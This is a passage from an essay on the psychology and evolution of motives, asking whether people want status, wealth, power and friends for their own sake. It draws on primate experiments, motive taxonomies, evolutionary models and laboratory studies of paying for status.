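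An object with no appeal of its own can therefore become worth working for because it can be exchanged for something else. But the chimpanzees may never have wanted chips for their own sake. Moos usually lifted the handle at least a hundred times in ten minutes when he started with no chips, but he lifted it only thirteen times when Wolfe gave him thirty chips beforehand. He seems to have wanted a certain number of grapes, unlike Mill's miser, who wants more money the more he has. A stronger test would be to disconnect the vending machine permanently and see how long the animals kept working.

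Trader, a capuchin monkey, is a better candidate for a miser. He could exchange chips of four colours for orange, peanuts, banana or bread. He did not eat bread, but he sometimes handed over bread chips anyway, and also yellow chips that bought nothing, usually when he had just eaten a lot. Natural History concludes that he enjoyed making a deal. He may have, but a full monkey with a strong habit of trading might also hand over chips simply because the experimenter was holding out his hand for them.

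The chimpanzees' rank determined who got the chips. Bula took nearly all of them, bought slices of orange with them, and gave Bimba the peel. Velt took Bimba's chips but stopped collecting any when Moos was around, because Moos would take them. An animal in this position has many chances to learn that rank leads to food, and a follower of Hull would say that this is why it comes to want rank.

The theory has more trouble explaining behavior that continues after the rewards stop. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell soon stops if no food follows. Harlow points out that drives derived from hunger and thirst also fade fairly quickly, yet misers go on hoarding for decades. Judson Brown, a psychologist in Hull's tradition, suggested in 1953 that what people learn is anxiety about being without money. Learned fears last much longer than learned likings, so a child who often saw his parents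 frightened by bills might work for money all his life. This resembles Hobbes's explanation of the miser, except that the fear doesn't depend on calculation. If Brown is right, a miser counting his coins should feel relief rather than delight.

### Motives that outlive their purpose

Allport gave up the assumption that a learned want continues to depend on whatever first produced it, and he called this independence functional autonomy. A man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. A craftsman cannot bring himself to do slipshod work even when careful work costs him money. A mother who did not want her child looks after him at first because the neighbours would talk if she didn't, and ends up devoted to him as a grown man, though he brings her only expense and disgrace. Each adult motive has a history that may go back to infancy, but it no longer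 draws its force from there.

He supported the idea with experiments as well as anecdotes. Rats that had learned a task when hungry would often perform it when full. A month after an experimenter painted rats' ears with an irritant, the rats were still scratching, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. Factory workers who had sped up to earn bonuses kept up the faster pace after the bonuses ended. Allport even includes a mollusc that, when moved to a laboratory, went on burrowing in time with the tides for several days, though it would be odd to call that a motive. Much of this evidence shows only that behaviour persists, as the overtrained rats in the devaluation experiments also showed.

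The human examples are better, but in most of them the behavior could still serve another end. Allport's businessman has long been rich enough to feel secure, yet he works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry out his plans. He may still want the respect of other businessmen, and if so, his ambition is still not autonomous, because it serves that end.

McDougall asked why, if habits can turn into drives, the most practised habits do not become the strongest drives. People get dressed every day, for example, without developing a passion for it. Allport replied that only unfinished skills become drives. A learner is eager to drive, but once he has mastered driving he does it only to get somewhere. Learning, art and love can hold a person's interest for life because nobody ever completes them. The same could apply to status and wealth, since there is always a higher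 post or a larger fortune to gain. But this does not explain why few people come to love housework, which is never finished either.

So Allport says that some means become ends but does not explain why these do and others don't. Two students take the same compulsory course, and one stays absorbed in the subject for life while the other drops it when the course ends. We can apply his principle to both outcomes afterwards, but we could not have used it to predict them. Allport wanted a theory that left room for each person's peculiarities, and he thought adult motives were almost infinitely varied. But his principle does not help us settle whether Ruth was born wanting respect or learned to want it.

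### Cloth mothers and wire mothers

Children usually remain attached to their mothers long after they stop depending on them for food. Under Allport's principle, the attachment could have begun with feeding and then become independent of it. Harlow thought it had never depended on feeding. To decide between these explanations, someone had to watch an attachment form from birth, with milk separated from everything else a mother provides.

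Harlow did this at the University of Wisconsin with eight newborn macaque monkeys. Each had two artificial mothers attached to its cage. One was a block of wood covered with sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. Both were warm. For four of the infants only the cloth mother gave milk, and for the other four only the wire mother did. For 165 days, Harlow used automatic equipment to record how long each infant spent on each mother.

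Both groups strongly preferred the cloth mother, although the second group should have become attached to the wire one if infants learn to love whatever feeds them. Harlow and Zimmerman (1959), in *Affectional responses in the infant monkey*, stress that the infants fed by the wire mother did not become more responsive to her as they grew, although every feed was another chance to associate her with milk. Harlow had found that they became less responsive. *Love in Infant Monkeys* (Harlow, 1959) describes a test in which a mechanical teddy bear walked towards the infants beating a drum. The frightened infants overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them. In a strange room, the cloth mother's presence halved their crouching, rocking and crying, while the wire mother's made no difference.

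This refuted, for these monkeys, the claim that an infant becomes attached to its mother because she feeds it, but not the wider claim that attachment is learned. Harlow had found that infants also like soft contact without having to learn to. A follower of Hull could add soft contact to the primary drives and say that the monkeys learned to love the cloth mother because she was soft.

Two of Harlow's other observations suggest that the monkeys wanted their own cloth mother in particular. They must have learned this, because nothing in them at birth could have specified her. When she was missing from the strange room, the monkeys clutched a cloth diaper, but it never calmed them. Later, after they had lived with her for five months and then been separated from her, Harlow put her in the room under a clear plastic box. They could see but not touch her, and they were only slightly more upset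 than when they could hold her. Softness alone was not enough to calm them, and they could do without it for a while if she was there.

Harlow also raised four monkeys with no mother of any kind until they were 250 days old. When he gave them a cloth mother and a wire one, they screamed and kept as far away as they could. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. Nine hours was about half what the first group had spent, so early experience probably mattered, though Harlow notes that the difference in age makes the comparison uncertain.

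These findings don't bear directly on status or money, but they showed that Hull's list was too short. It left out curiosity as well as contact. Robert Butler had shown that monkeys shut in a dim box would keep opening a door for hours just to look out. If infants have an unlearned liking for contact and a curiosity that does not depend on food, they might also have an unlearned liking for being admired, so experimenters had to look for it instead of ruling it out in advance.

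### How psychologists made the later lists

The best-known list, in Abraham Maslow's *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943), is older than these experiments. Maslow wrote that lists of drives would get psychology nowhere, but he proposed five kinds of basic need: bodily necessities, safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation, which means doing what one is fitted for. He described them as apparently "the only ends in themselves". Esteem includes reputation and prestige as well as confidence in one's own strength and competence, so Maslow counted status as something wanted for its own sake. He did not list wealth as a separate need, and explained the desire for savings accounts and insurance by the need for safety.

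Maslow drew his theory mainly from his clinical experience, and Illinois State University's page on him describes the theory's empirical support as very limited. He also allowed that some people who seem to put esteem before love really want esteem as a means to love, because they believe that others love the strong and self-assured. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* (2017) points out that his hierarchy gives only the order in which needs become urgent. That order does not show whether people want one thing for the sake of another, so it cannot settle how common such people are.

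David McClelland, at Harvard, did not trust people to report their own motives, so he asked them to write stories about ambiguous pictures. He then counted how often the characters tried to do something well, to be close to someone or to have an effect on other people. He called these the needs for achievement, affiliation and power. To find out how a concern with power appears in a story, Joseph Veroff compared stories by student candidates awaiting the results of a campus election with stories by other students. Researchers can use the method to detect a preoccupation with power that a person does not admit, but not to show that it is innate. In the 1950s McClelland believed that people learn all such motives.

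By 1992, Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, had asked people in twenty countries to rate more than fifty values as guiding principles in their lives, and had mapped which ratings went together. He sorted the values into ten types, most of which he had predicted from what individuals and groups need to survive and cooperate. One type, power, combines social status, wealth and authority over others. The questionnaire listed goals separately from ways of behaving, following an older division between terminal and instrumental values, but Schwartz found that this made little difference to the map.

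Steven Reiss of Ohio State University separated motives that Schwartz had grouped together. He and Susan Havercamp began with more than 300 statements about what people want, and in 1998 they reported fifteen groups. Reiss later added a desire to save, and his list from 2000 has sixteen desires, including separate ones for status, power, saving and social contact. He regarded all sixteen as things people want for their own sake.

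Reiss's evidence was a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements into the same factor when people who agree strongly with one tend to agree strongly with the others. Separate factors for status and power mean that people who want a lot of one do not necessarily want a lot of the other. This could be true even if everyone wanted both only as a means to other things.

Suppose everyone wants safety with a strength of 10, and wants status and power only as far as they expect each to bring safety. Half of them think status has a 0.8 chance of bringing safety, and half think the chance is 0.2. Their expectations of power are split the same way, independently of their expectations of status. Each person then wants status with a strength of 8 or 2, and power with a strength of 8 or 2, and all four combinations are equally common. The correlation between the two wants is zero, so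 a factor analysis would separate them, yet both would disappear if everyone were safe. In the expected-utility formula, these people have the same U and differ only in P(O | A).

The method can also wrongly combine two underived wants. If both tend to be strong in the same people, the questionnaire statements about them will end up in one factor, which may be why Schwartz's "power" includes both status and wealth. The method also cannot find a desire that the questionnaire does not ask about.

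### Wealth, fame and well-being

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, psychologists at the University of Rochester who developed self-determination theory, used a stricter standard. They counted something as a need only if people everywhere do better when they have it and worse when they lack it, whether or not they say they want it. By 2000 they recognised just three needs: autonomy (acting willingly and not under pressure), competence, and relatedness (closeness to others). They classed wealth, fame and good looks as extrinsic goals, which depend on rewards or on other people's opinions.

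The lists differ on status, power and resources. They come closest to agreeing on allies, although most include a desire for affection or company rather than for a coalition.

| List | Status | Power | Resources | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall | self-assertion | self-assertion | acquisition | herding instinct |
| Maslow | esteem | partly esteem | serve safety | love |
| McClelland | partly power | power | none | affiliation |
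| Schwartz | power | power | power | partly benevolence |
| Reiss | status | power | saving | social contact |
| Deci and Ryan | none | none | none | relatedness |

Tim Kasser and Ryan tested part of the theory in 1993. They asked young Americans how important it was to them to be rich, to accept themselves, to have close relationships and to help their community. Those who put money ahead of the other goals reported less vitality and more depression and anxiety. In one sample of eighteen-year-olds, interviewers also judged that those who put money first were coping less well with life. In a second paper, in 1996, Kasser and Ryan reported much the same for fame and appearance.

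Later studies mostly agree, but the effect is small. Helga Dittmar, Rod Bond and colleagues combined 259 samples in 2014 and found an average correlation of −0.15 between materialism and well-being, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences in well-being between people. In 2023 Emma Bradshaw and colleagues reviewed 105 studies with about 70,000 participants and found that lower well-being was linked more strongly to giving wealth, fame and beauty priority over other goals than to wanting them.

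These are correlations, and unhappiness may come before the desire for money. Kasser and colleagues found in 1995 that teenagers who valued money most tended to have less affectionate mothers, which would fit Brown's suggestion that the desire for money grows out of anxiety. In 2001 Abhishek Srivastava, Edwin Locke and Kathryn Bartol asked business students and entrepreneurs why they wanted money. The link with unhappiness came from those who wanted it to outdo others, gain power or overcome self-doubt. Once the researchers took these reasons into account, the importance people placed on money no longer predicted lower well-being. At least for people with these motives, money seems to have been a means to something like status.

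Even a strong link would not show that people want wealth only as a means, since people can want something for its own sake even if it makes them miserable. Deci and Ryan allow for this, and suggest that people who cannot satisfy the three needs may pursue money or fame as a substitute. On this view, people may want wealth for its own sake, but that want derives from an unmet need.

### The need to belong

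In *The Need to Belong*, Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary (1995) proposed nine criteria for a fundamental motive. These include the four that Anderson and colleagues later applied to status, one of which is that the motive must not derive from another. A fundamental motive should also operate in all but adverse conditions, affect both feelings and thoughts, lead people to seek what satisfies it until they have enough, and help explain patterns that historians and economists study. Baumeister and Leary had in mind the need for a few lasting relationships with frequent, pleasant contact and mutual concern. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, recall that before that paper social psychologists had paid more attention to motives within the individual, such as self-esteem and consistency.

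The need to belong seems to have a limit, as hunger does. Baumeister and Leary conclude that having two close relationships instead of none can transform a person's health and happiness, while having eight instead of six may hardly matter. People who lose a relationship recover best if they form another. Women in prison, cut off from their families, often formed new ones in which fellow prisoners acted as husband, child or grandparent. Baumeister and Leary admit that much of this evidence is ambiguous. For example, people who fall in love may see less of their friends because they have less time, not because they need them less.

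Hobbes would say that people join groups for protection, and danger does usually make groups more cohesive. But American veterans of the Second World War who had fought together and lost comrades still had the strongest ties forty years later, when they no longer had an enemy to protect one another from. This is close to a removal test, and it suggests that the men wanted each other's company for its own sake. Allport could reply that a bond formed for safety had become autonomous.

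Baumeister and Leary claim that the need to belong does not derive from another motive, but they say this is probably the least well supported part of their theory. They found no clear evidence that it does, but they also thought it hard to collect compelling evidence that any motive is not derived from another.

They were bolder in deriving other motives from belonging. They suggested that people seek approval because others will not bond with someone they disapprove of. They followed the historian Leo Braudy in tracing the desire for fame to a dream of lasting acceptance, and the political theorist Hans Morgenthau in treating the pursuit of power as an attempt to escape loneliness. Morgenthau added that this attempt often fails, and that rulers therefore also demand their subjects' love. Other psychologists extended the argument to status, holding that people want respect because groups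 keep the members they respect.

If the need to belong fully explained the wish for status, that wish should weaken once a person has enough close relationships. Someone with a happy marriage and several devoted friends should care little about a title. Everyday experience gives some reason to doubt this, since loved and popular people often compete hard for rank. The prediction is harder to test if belonging covers more than close relationships. Gabriel (2021), in *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Baumeister and Leary's Seminal Paper*, describes how researchers have since widened the need to include all kinds of social connection. If strangers' respect counts as connection, a happily married person who still wants a title has not yet had enough connection, and explaining the wish for status by belonging does little more than rename it.

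## Why evolution might make a means into an end

Allport could not say why people come to want some useful things for their own sake and not others. Natural selection offers a possible answer. Animals that enjoyed sweet things ate more ripe fruit and left more descendants than animals that didn't, even though they knew nothing about calories. If the same happened with respect or friendship, people may have an unlearned liking for them, even though that liking spread only because it helped their ancestors leave more descendants.

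### Adaptations and fitness

*Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1996) gives two reasons to reject the idea that people are trying to have as many descendants as possible, even though biologists explain traits by their effect on reproduction. The first is that a person has no single reproductive interest to pursue, because her genes do not all gain from the same outcome. For example, the genes in her mitochondria pass only through daughters, while most of her other genes do equally well through sons.

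Their second reason is that selection builds adaptations, mechanisms that spread because they solved recurring problems in the species' past. People do what these mechanisms dispose them to do without needing to calculate the effect on their fitness. Since a complex mechanism takes many generations to form, it fits past conditions and may be useless in present ones. Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010), in *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*, use the example of migrating birds. Shortening days prompt the birds to migrate to food and mating sites, but they probably don't know that day length is connected to either.

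We still need a reason to think that people who wanted rank for its own sake would have raised more children than people who wanted it only because they had worked out that rank helps people raise children.

### Liking as a substitute for knowledge

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that evolution made people want things like food and sex for their own sake because people don't fully understand what leads to what. In their model, someone who did would leave the most descendants by caring only about descendants, since any extra liking for food or sex would sometimes lead her to choices that left fewer. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a birth, and the chance varies with age and health. A small mutation can make people like sex a little more, whereas it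 would take a great many to give them knowledge of these probabilities.

The model has a single choice. A person accepts or rejects some option, such as a chance to eat. She succeeds, which might mean surviving long enough to reproduce, with probability p if she accepts and q if she rejects. She gets an imperfect signal about each probability and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. This is the crucial assumption, because with a correct rule for every kind of situation she would not need any likings. Success is worth 1 to her and failure 0. Accepting also gives her an immediate utility y, whatever happens afterwards. If δ is her estimate of p − q, she accepts when

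y + δ > 0.

Selection favours the y that makes success most likely. Let Δ be the true value of p − q, and suppose that Δ tends to be higher when her estimate is higher. The best y then satisfies

E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0.

She is undecided when δ = −y, and the equation requires that accepting and rejecting be equally good for her, on average, in those cases. So y should be zero only if the two options are equally good, on average, when she thinks they are.

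We can apply this to rank with an invented example. A small band sometimes offers a woman a leading role, which brings rank but also work and envy. If she refuses, she has a 50 per cent chance of raising a child to adulthood. If she accepts, her chance is 40, 55 or 70 per cent, depending on how much work and envy the role brings, and the three cases are equally common. Many of the benefits of rank arrive years later, so she always underestimates her chance in the role by 10 percentage points.

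| Burden of the role | True gain | Gain she expects | No liking for rank (y = 0) | Mild liking (y = 0.10) | Strong liking (y = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | −0.10 | −0.20 | refuses | refuses | accepts |
| Ordinary | +0.05 | −0.05 | refuses | accepts | accepts |
| Light | +0.20 | +0.10 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Average chance of success | | | 56.7% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

A mild liking for rank lets her do as well as if she knew the true chances, even though she still misjudges every one of them. But she does worse with a strong liking than with none.

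The best liking depends only on the mistakes she makes when she is close to undecided, not on how useful rank is on average. Suppose the true gain is always 0.1 plus half the gain she expects. She then overestimates large gains, expecting 0.6 when the truth is 0.4. But when she expects to lose 0.2, she would actually lose nothing, so the best y is 0.2. If her expectations were less reliable, and the true gain was 0.1 plus only a quarter of what she expected, the best y would rise to 0.4. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't choose to stop blinking for long, since people are unlikely ever to have good evidence that stopping would be wise.

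The economist Arthur Robson made a related argument in 2001. As Samuelson and Swinkels summarise it, people in new surroundings have to learn from experience what is good for them, and someone who counted only descendants would have too few results to learn from. A forager might have six children but eat thousands of meals. If she enjoys certain nutrients, each meal helps her learn which local plants to look for.

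Neither argument is specific to status, and the first could support the opposite conclusion. If people near the point of indecision overrated what rank would do for them, the best y would be negative and selection would favour a mild distaste for rank. Samuelson and Swinkels also point out that people who like sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need to like courtship too. Likewise, our ancestors would not have needed to like rank for its own sake if they had understood what it brought them.

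### Competing for rank without liking it

People who understand what rank brings may compete hard for it without wanting it for its own sake. *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1991) shows this in a model of marriage and saving that explicitly leaves status out of everyone's utility function. People in the model care about what they and their sons consume and about whom the men marry. Women differ in some quality that money cannot buy, and a woman with several suitors accepts the richest.

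In the simplest version, all the fathers start with the same wealth. The father whose son will marry last saves what he would have saved anyway, since saving less could not make the match any worse. The other fathers save more than they otherwise would, to leave their sons richer than their rivals. Any father could copy any other, so in equilibrium they all end up as well off as the one whose son marries last, because a son's better marriage is worth exactly what his father gave up to secure it. In the longer version, over many generations, nearly every family saves extra and none ever moves up or down the ranking.

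The model also has what Cole and colleagues call an aristocratic equilibrium, in which a man inherits his father's rank and marries the woman who corresponds to it. If he marries anyone else, his descendants fall to the bottom for good. Families save only what they would have saved with no competition for wives. This equilibrium holds only under certain conditions, because men near the bottom have little rank to lose and may try to outbid those above them. Where it does hold, people have the same tastes as in the society where men compete for wives through wealth, but a visitor who compared the two might conclude that only one of them loves money. In the version published in 1992, Cole and colleagues offer this as a way to explain differences in growth between countries without assuming that their people want different things.

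The two models predict different behavior when the payoff disappears. If a law required all marriages to be decided by lottery, the fathers who had been saving for their sons' marriages would stop saving extra as soon as they believed the law would last. But if the woman with a mild liking for rank learned that a leading role no longer made any difference to her children, she would still accept the role, even if it lowered her chance of success by 9 points. Only selection over many generations would remove her liking for rank.

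This test is harder to apply to real people, because rank affects much more than marriage. Cole and colleagues mention a good place in church or at the dinner table, the cemetery plot with the best view, and "a respectful audience when one speaks". A marriage lottery would leave all of these in place. The last item is also a problem for their interpretation. They use "status" for a person's place in the queue for such goods, but a respectful audience is a large part of what we mean by status when we ask whether Ruth wants it for its own sake. If people in the model want to be listened to with respect for its own sake, then status in this sense is one of their terminal values.

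The models disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about knowledge. The fathers in one model know exactly how wealth leads to marriage, and Samuelson and Swinkels's result implies that selection would not give such people a liking for rank. So the evolutionary case for a liking for rank depends on how badly our ancestors judged its effects. Samuelson and Swinkels guess that people are fairly well informed about social matters, more so than about the risks of a hunting trip, for example. If they are right, their theory supports an innate liking for food much more strongly than one for status. It may still lend some support to a liking for status, since a person who gets help in old age may have little idea that she owes it to a reputation she earned at thirty.

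### Allies in a crisis

People are probably worse at judging the value of close friends, because a life without them may seem safe for years, and people may learn that they needed one only when it is too late. Samuelson and Swinkels discuss a similar problem in explaining why people are more afraid of snakes than of mushrooms. Someone who eats a bad mushroom usually just gets sick and doesn't eat it again. In their example, someone who crosses a swamp full of snakes might notice nothing 999 times in 1,000 and die the other time. She would conclude from experience that the swamp was safe until a snake killed her, so it helps to be born with a fear of snakes.

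Tooby and Cosmides use the "banker's paradox" to explain why a crisis is so dangerous for someone without friends. Banks prefer to lend to people who don't need the money, since those who need it most are the least likely to repay. Hunter-gatherers faced the same problem when deciding whom to help. A woman with a broken leg or a long illness needs help most but is least likely to live to return it. A helper is more likely to benefit from saving a drowning person with a branch than from months of nursing with an uncertain result. Selection should therefore have favoured abandoning people in the worst kinds of trouble, and also any trait that protected a person from being abandoned.

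One protection is to be hard to replace. Suppose Zoe brings a camp 10 units of meat a month, but other hunters would supply 9 of them if she died. Yara provides only 5 units' worth of medicine a month, but nobody else knows how to make it. The camp would lose 1 unit a month without Zoe and 5 without Yara. If nursing either of them would take the equivalent of 3 units for each month she could be expected to go on contributing, the camp would save Yara and let Zoe die, although Zoe contributes twice as much.

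Tooby and Cosmides infer that people should want others to value their distinctive qualities, look for groups that lack what they can offer, and feel jealous when someone with the same talents joins. They think the pressure to be valued in this way may partly explain why people want status, which they distinguish from dominance. Ruth, for example, might be pleased to be the only pharmacist at her hospital who understands a difficult class of drugs, and annoyed when the hospital hires another. On this account, the function of her wish to be admired is to secure help in an emergency, but she may not be thinking of emergencies, and she might still want admiration if she had excellent insurance.

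The theory makes a similar prediction about friendship. In good times a devoted friend and a casual one may behave much the same, so people should pay special attention to who helped them when helping required a sacrifice. Tooby and Cosmides suggest this is why people say they will never forget such help. They also suggest that safe modern lives rarely test friends in this way, so someone may have many pleasant acquaintances and still feel unsure whether anyone really cares about her.

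People also need allies who aren't friends, and evolutionary psychologists have proposed a set of mechanisms for coalitions, groups of two to, rarely, hundreds of people who cooperate with one another and compete with outsiders. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* takes from the psychologist Daphne Bugental a list of evolved motives in which joining and maintaining coalitions is separate from attachment, exchange between equals and managing unequal power. Coalition partners can be useful without doing anyone a favour. Tooby and Cosmides note that a person your enemies fear may be a better associate than someone who reliably returns favours but has quite different tastes. Someone who shares your enemy will fight him for her own reasons, and you benefit whether or not she likes you.

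### Why a calculating friend is worth less

Nothing so far shows that people must value friends for their own sake, since a calculating person could also see that friends are useful in a crisis and make some. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank gave a reason why this might not work. A friend who cares about you only for what you provide has a reason to leave when you stop providing it, and he cannot remove that reason by promising to stay. If you can tell he thinks this way, you will look for someone else. Emotions that would make him stay when he no longer gains from the friendship can therefore benefit him, as long as other people can recognise them.

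Suppose Ana will give her closest friend 8 units of help over the years. She has an even chance of becoming seriously ill, in which case the friend would lose 10 units by nursing her and later get 6 back. A calculating friend would leave, because he would lose 4 units overall by nursing her. A friend who loves her would stay, and his average gain from the friendship would be 8 − ½ × 4, or 6 units. If Ana can tell the two apart, she chooses the one who loves her, and the other gets nothing.

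If Ana cannot tell them apart, the calculating friend gets the full 8 and does better. The argument therefore depends on real affection being hard to fake. Frank thought that emotions show in the face and voice in ways people find hard to control, and Tooby and Cosmides expect people to have become good at spotting false friends. Concern for his reputation could also lead a man to nurse Ana without loving her, if others would shun him for deserting her and he would lose more than 4 units as a result. Frank's argument matters most when nobody else is watching, or when a man would lose more by helping than by damaging his reputation.

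This is a better argument for a terminal value than the one from ignorance, since it applies even to people who understand everything. The benefit of being chosen as a friend goes to people who would stay even when they gain nothing by staying. Someone who valued a friend only as a means would not stay, so he would be a worse friend and lose that benefit. The argument does not extend to money, which buys the same amount whether or not its owner loves it. Wanting respect for its own sake also doesn't usually make others respect a person more, and it may make them respect the person less.

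The argument also fits some alliances better than others. Two department heads who both need a larger budget can rely on each other's votes without affection, because neither is tempted to defect. Affection becomes useful when allies' interests may diverge, as with soldiers who would each be safer if they ran away. So we should expect people to value friends and comrades for their own sake more than they value committee allies.

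Frank's argument supports the claim that people care about particular friends, but wanting to have friends is a different desire. A lonely man wants friends before he has a particular friend to care about. Tooby and Cosmides expect people to have this desire too, and to feel it more strongly when they have few friends or doubt the ones they have.

Tooby and Cosmides also say that because people have time for only a few close friends, they should compare what each friendship brings and sometimes replace one friend with another. The possibility of being replaced keeps both sides generous. This fits less comfortably with Frank, because a friend who left as soon as someone better came along would be the kind Ana was trying to avoid. Tooby and Cosmides do have a way to reduce the conflict. If Ben finds Ana uniquely valuable, he has a strong interest in keeping her alive, which makes him unusually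 valuable to her and gives her a stronger interest in him. A slight preference could grow in this way until hardly anyone else could compete. This would make people loyal in most cases, though perhaps not to a friend who had permanently lost whatever started the process.

### Prestige and the rebuilt pyramid

Rank can also come from knowing things that others want to learn. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that this is how prestige evolved, and Kenrick and colleagues adopt their account. Hunting, fishing and building canoes take a lot of technical knowledge, and copying a successful person is much quicker than trial and error. But learners have to get close to an expert to copy him, so they defer to him and do him favours, more or less in exchange for his company.

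This account explains the learners' behaviour better than the expert's wish for admiration. A good hunter whose admirers carry his meat home can see how he benefits from their admiration. He could therefore want it as a means, or learn to like it by association, as Mill described. The case for an innate liking is stronger when the benefits are harder for him to trace to admiration, such as mates or the help he gets when he is ill.

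Kenrick and colleagues treat status as a motive in its own right. They revised Maslow's pyramid of needs because they thought he had combined three questions: what a motive is for, when in life it appears, and what gives it priority at a given moment. Their version begins with bodily needs and self-protection, followed by affiliation and then status. At the top, they replaced self-actualisation with finding a mate, keeping one and raising children. The levels overlap, because a parent can still want status and a starving artist still thinks about food. Wealth and power do not have levels of their own.

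*Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (2010) removes self-actualisation from Maslow's hierarchy because musicians and poets who develop their talents often gain fame and admirers as well. It grants that a poet may have no conscious wish for status, but argues that self-actualisation and the pursuit of status have the same function and come from a common motivational system. A commentary in the same issue, *What Happened to Self-Actualization?* (2010), welcomes the revision but calls it premature to reduce self-actualisation to the pursuit of status.

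The commentary seems right, at least if the aim is to list what people want. Two wants can have the same function and still be separate. If sharing a function made them a single want, the wish for status would be part of the wish for mates, since Kenrick and colleagues explain much of the value of status, especially for men, by its effect on mating. They keep status separate because they think it solved a distinct problem. That is a reason to look for a separate status drive, but the pyramid does not show that one exists, or that the poet's wish to write well is really a wish for rank.

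### Evidence for a dedicated drive

A trait can be useful without selection having produced a special mechanism for it, which is a general difficulty for these arguments. Reading is useful, but people learn it with abilities that evolved for other purposes. People might likewise learn to want respect because it keeps bringing them benefits. Kenrick and colleagues themselves mention that religious belief may be a by-product of mental abilities that evolved for other reasons, and the same could be true of ambition.

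Tooby and Cosmides accept that a mechanism's usefulness is not enough evidence for it. Following the biologist George Williams, they look for special design, a fit between trait and problem too precise and economical to be an accident. The eye is the standard example, since hardly any other arrangement of its parts would produce an image. In 1996, their own proposal fell well short of this standard. They thought the wish to be irreplaceable and the traits that go with it were clear from everyday life, but they knew of no experiments that specifically studied them.

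Questionnaires can help a little. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* used factor analysis to test whether proposed motives are distinct, and found, for example, that wanting to attract partners was distinct from both lust and love. But motives can be distinct in this way even if one is only a means to another, as with the people described earlier who want status and power only for safety.

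Better evidence would come from how people learn. Kenrick and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which rats and quail became ill after consuming something new. The rats, which look for food in the dark, learned to avoid its taste, while the quail, which feed by day, more readily learned to avoid its colour. A general ability to form associations would not explain this difference. If people have a drive for respect, they should show a comparable bias in learning. Suppose an experimenter gives young children equally good treats, equally often, after an admiring look and after a coloured light. If the children later work harder for the look, and keep working for it longer once the treats stop, the treats cannot explain the difference. Rewards from before the experiment might, so testing very young infants would be most informative.

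## Experiments on status, power and money since 2004

Unlike the philosophers, experimenters can create a little status or power in a laboratory, among strangers who will soon go home, and see what people will pay for it. If people give up money for a rank that brings them nothing else, they probably want the rank itself. This is the removal test with real money, and its reliability depends on how completely the experimenters have removed the other benefits. It also cannot show whether the want is innate, because the participants are adults who have had at least eighteen years to learn it.

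### Paying for applause

Huberman, Loch and Önçüler (2004), in *Status as a Valued Resource*, used a card game in five national cultures to test whether people would pay for status. In an early version, they divided 80 University of Pennsylvania students into groups of four and gave each student 30 cards. Each student sent some cards to the experimenter, who mixed the group's cards together and drew one, and the card's owner won the first stage. The experimenter then mixed the winner's remaining cards with enough blanks to make 30 and drew again. If the second card was not a blank, the winner received $20. Sending more cards improved a student's chance of reaching the second stage but reduced the chance of winning money there.

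For 44 of the students, that was the whole game. The experimenters told the other 36 that they would announce the winner of the first stage, and encouraged the rest of the group to congratulate him or her. The congratulations brought no money. If a student sends x cards and the other three send Y between them, the student's expected winnings in dollars are

20 × x/(x + Y) × (30 − x)/30.

If all four players care only about money and reason the same way, each should send about 13 cards. Students in the plain game sent 16.09 on average, and those who expected an announcement sent 17.72. For a student playing against three others from the plain game, sending the extra 1.63 cards would lower expected winnings by about 12 cents and raise the chance of applause from 25 to about 27 per cent. The difference between the groups is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

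The game removed some of the usual reasons for wanting status. The students could not talk to one another and left separately, so the winner had little chance to use a new reputation, although they all attended the same university and might have met again. A random draw chose the winner, so the applause wasn't evidence of merit. Aristotle's suggestion that people want honour to be sure of their own goodness therefore doesn't explain the result well.

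But applause is friendly as well as flattering, and the students may have wanted to feel liked. The announcement also drew attention to the first stage, which may have made winning it seem more important. Even without an announcement, students sent about three more cards than they should have if they cared only about money. Huberman and colleagues suggest that winning the first stage carried some status anyway. The students may also have enjoyed winning, or misjudged the odds.

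The whole increase came from the men, who sent 19.70 cards when they expected an announcement and 16.68 when they did not. The women sent about 15.3 in both versions. One of the four women who won applause said she had been a little embarrassed, so women may want status as much as men do but dislike getting it in this way. In the five-culture study, people gave up more for status in countries with a higher power distance index, a measure of how far people accept unequal power. People may learn from their society how much to want status, or an innate want may be stronger where rank is more visible, but five countries are too few to tell.

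Gary Charness, David Masclet and Marie Claire Villeval (2014) tested whether people care about rank when it brings no praise. They paid people a flat wage for a task, so ranking higher earned them nothing extra. People worked harder when they learned how they ranked, and some paid to sabotage other people's work or to inflate their own score. A person who buys a higher score learns nothing about her ability and receives no congratulations, so the people who cheated seem to have wanted the rank itself. But they may have learned to want it at school, where a higher rank does lead to other things.

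### Status and well-being

These experiments involve small amounts of money and show only that some people want status a little. The review by Anderson and colleagues offers evidence that status matters much more. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people whose status was one standard deviation higher reported well-being about 0.45 standard deviations higher. When business students graduated and joined new groups of colleagues, their happiness rose or fell with their status.

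A much larger survey, by Louis Tay and Ed Diener, covered more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. Respect predicted positive and negative feelings better than any other need they measured, in every region. However, they measured respect by asking people whether others had treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something, and people can feel proud of something without anyone admiring them for it.

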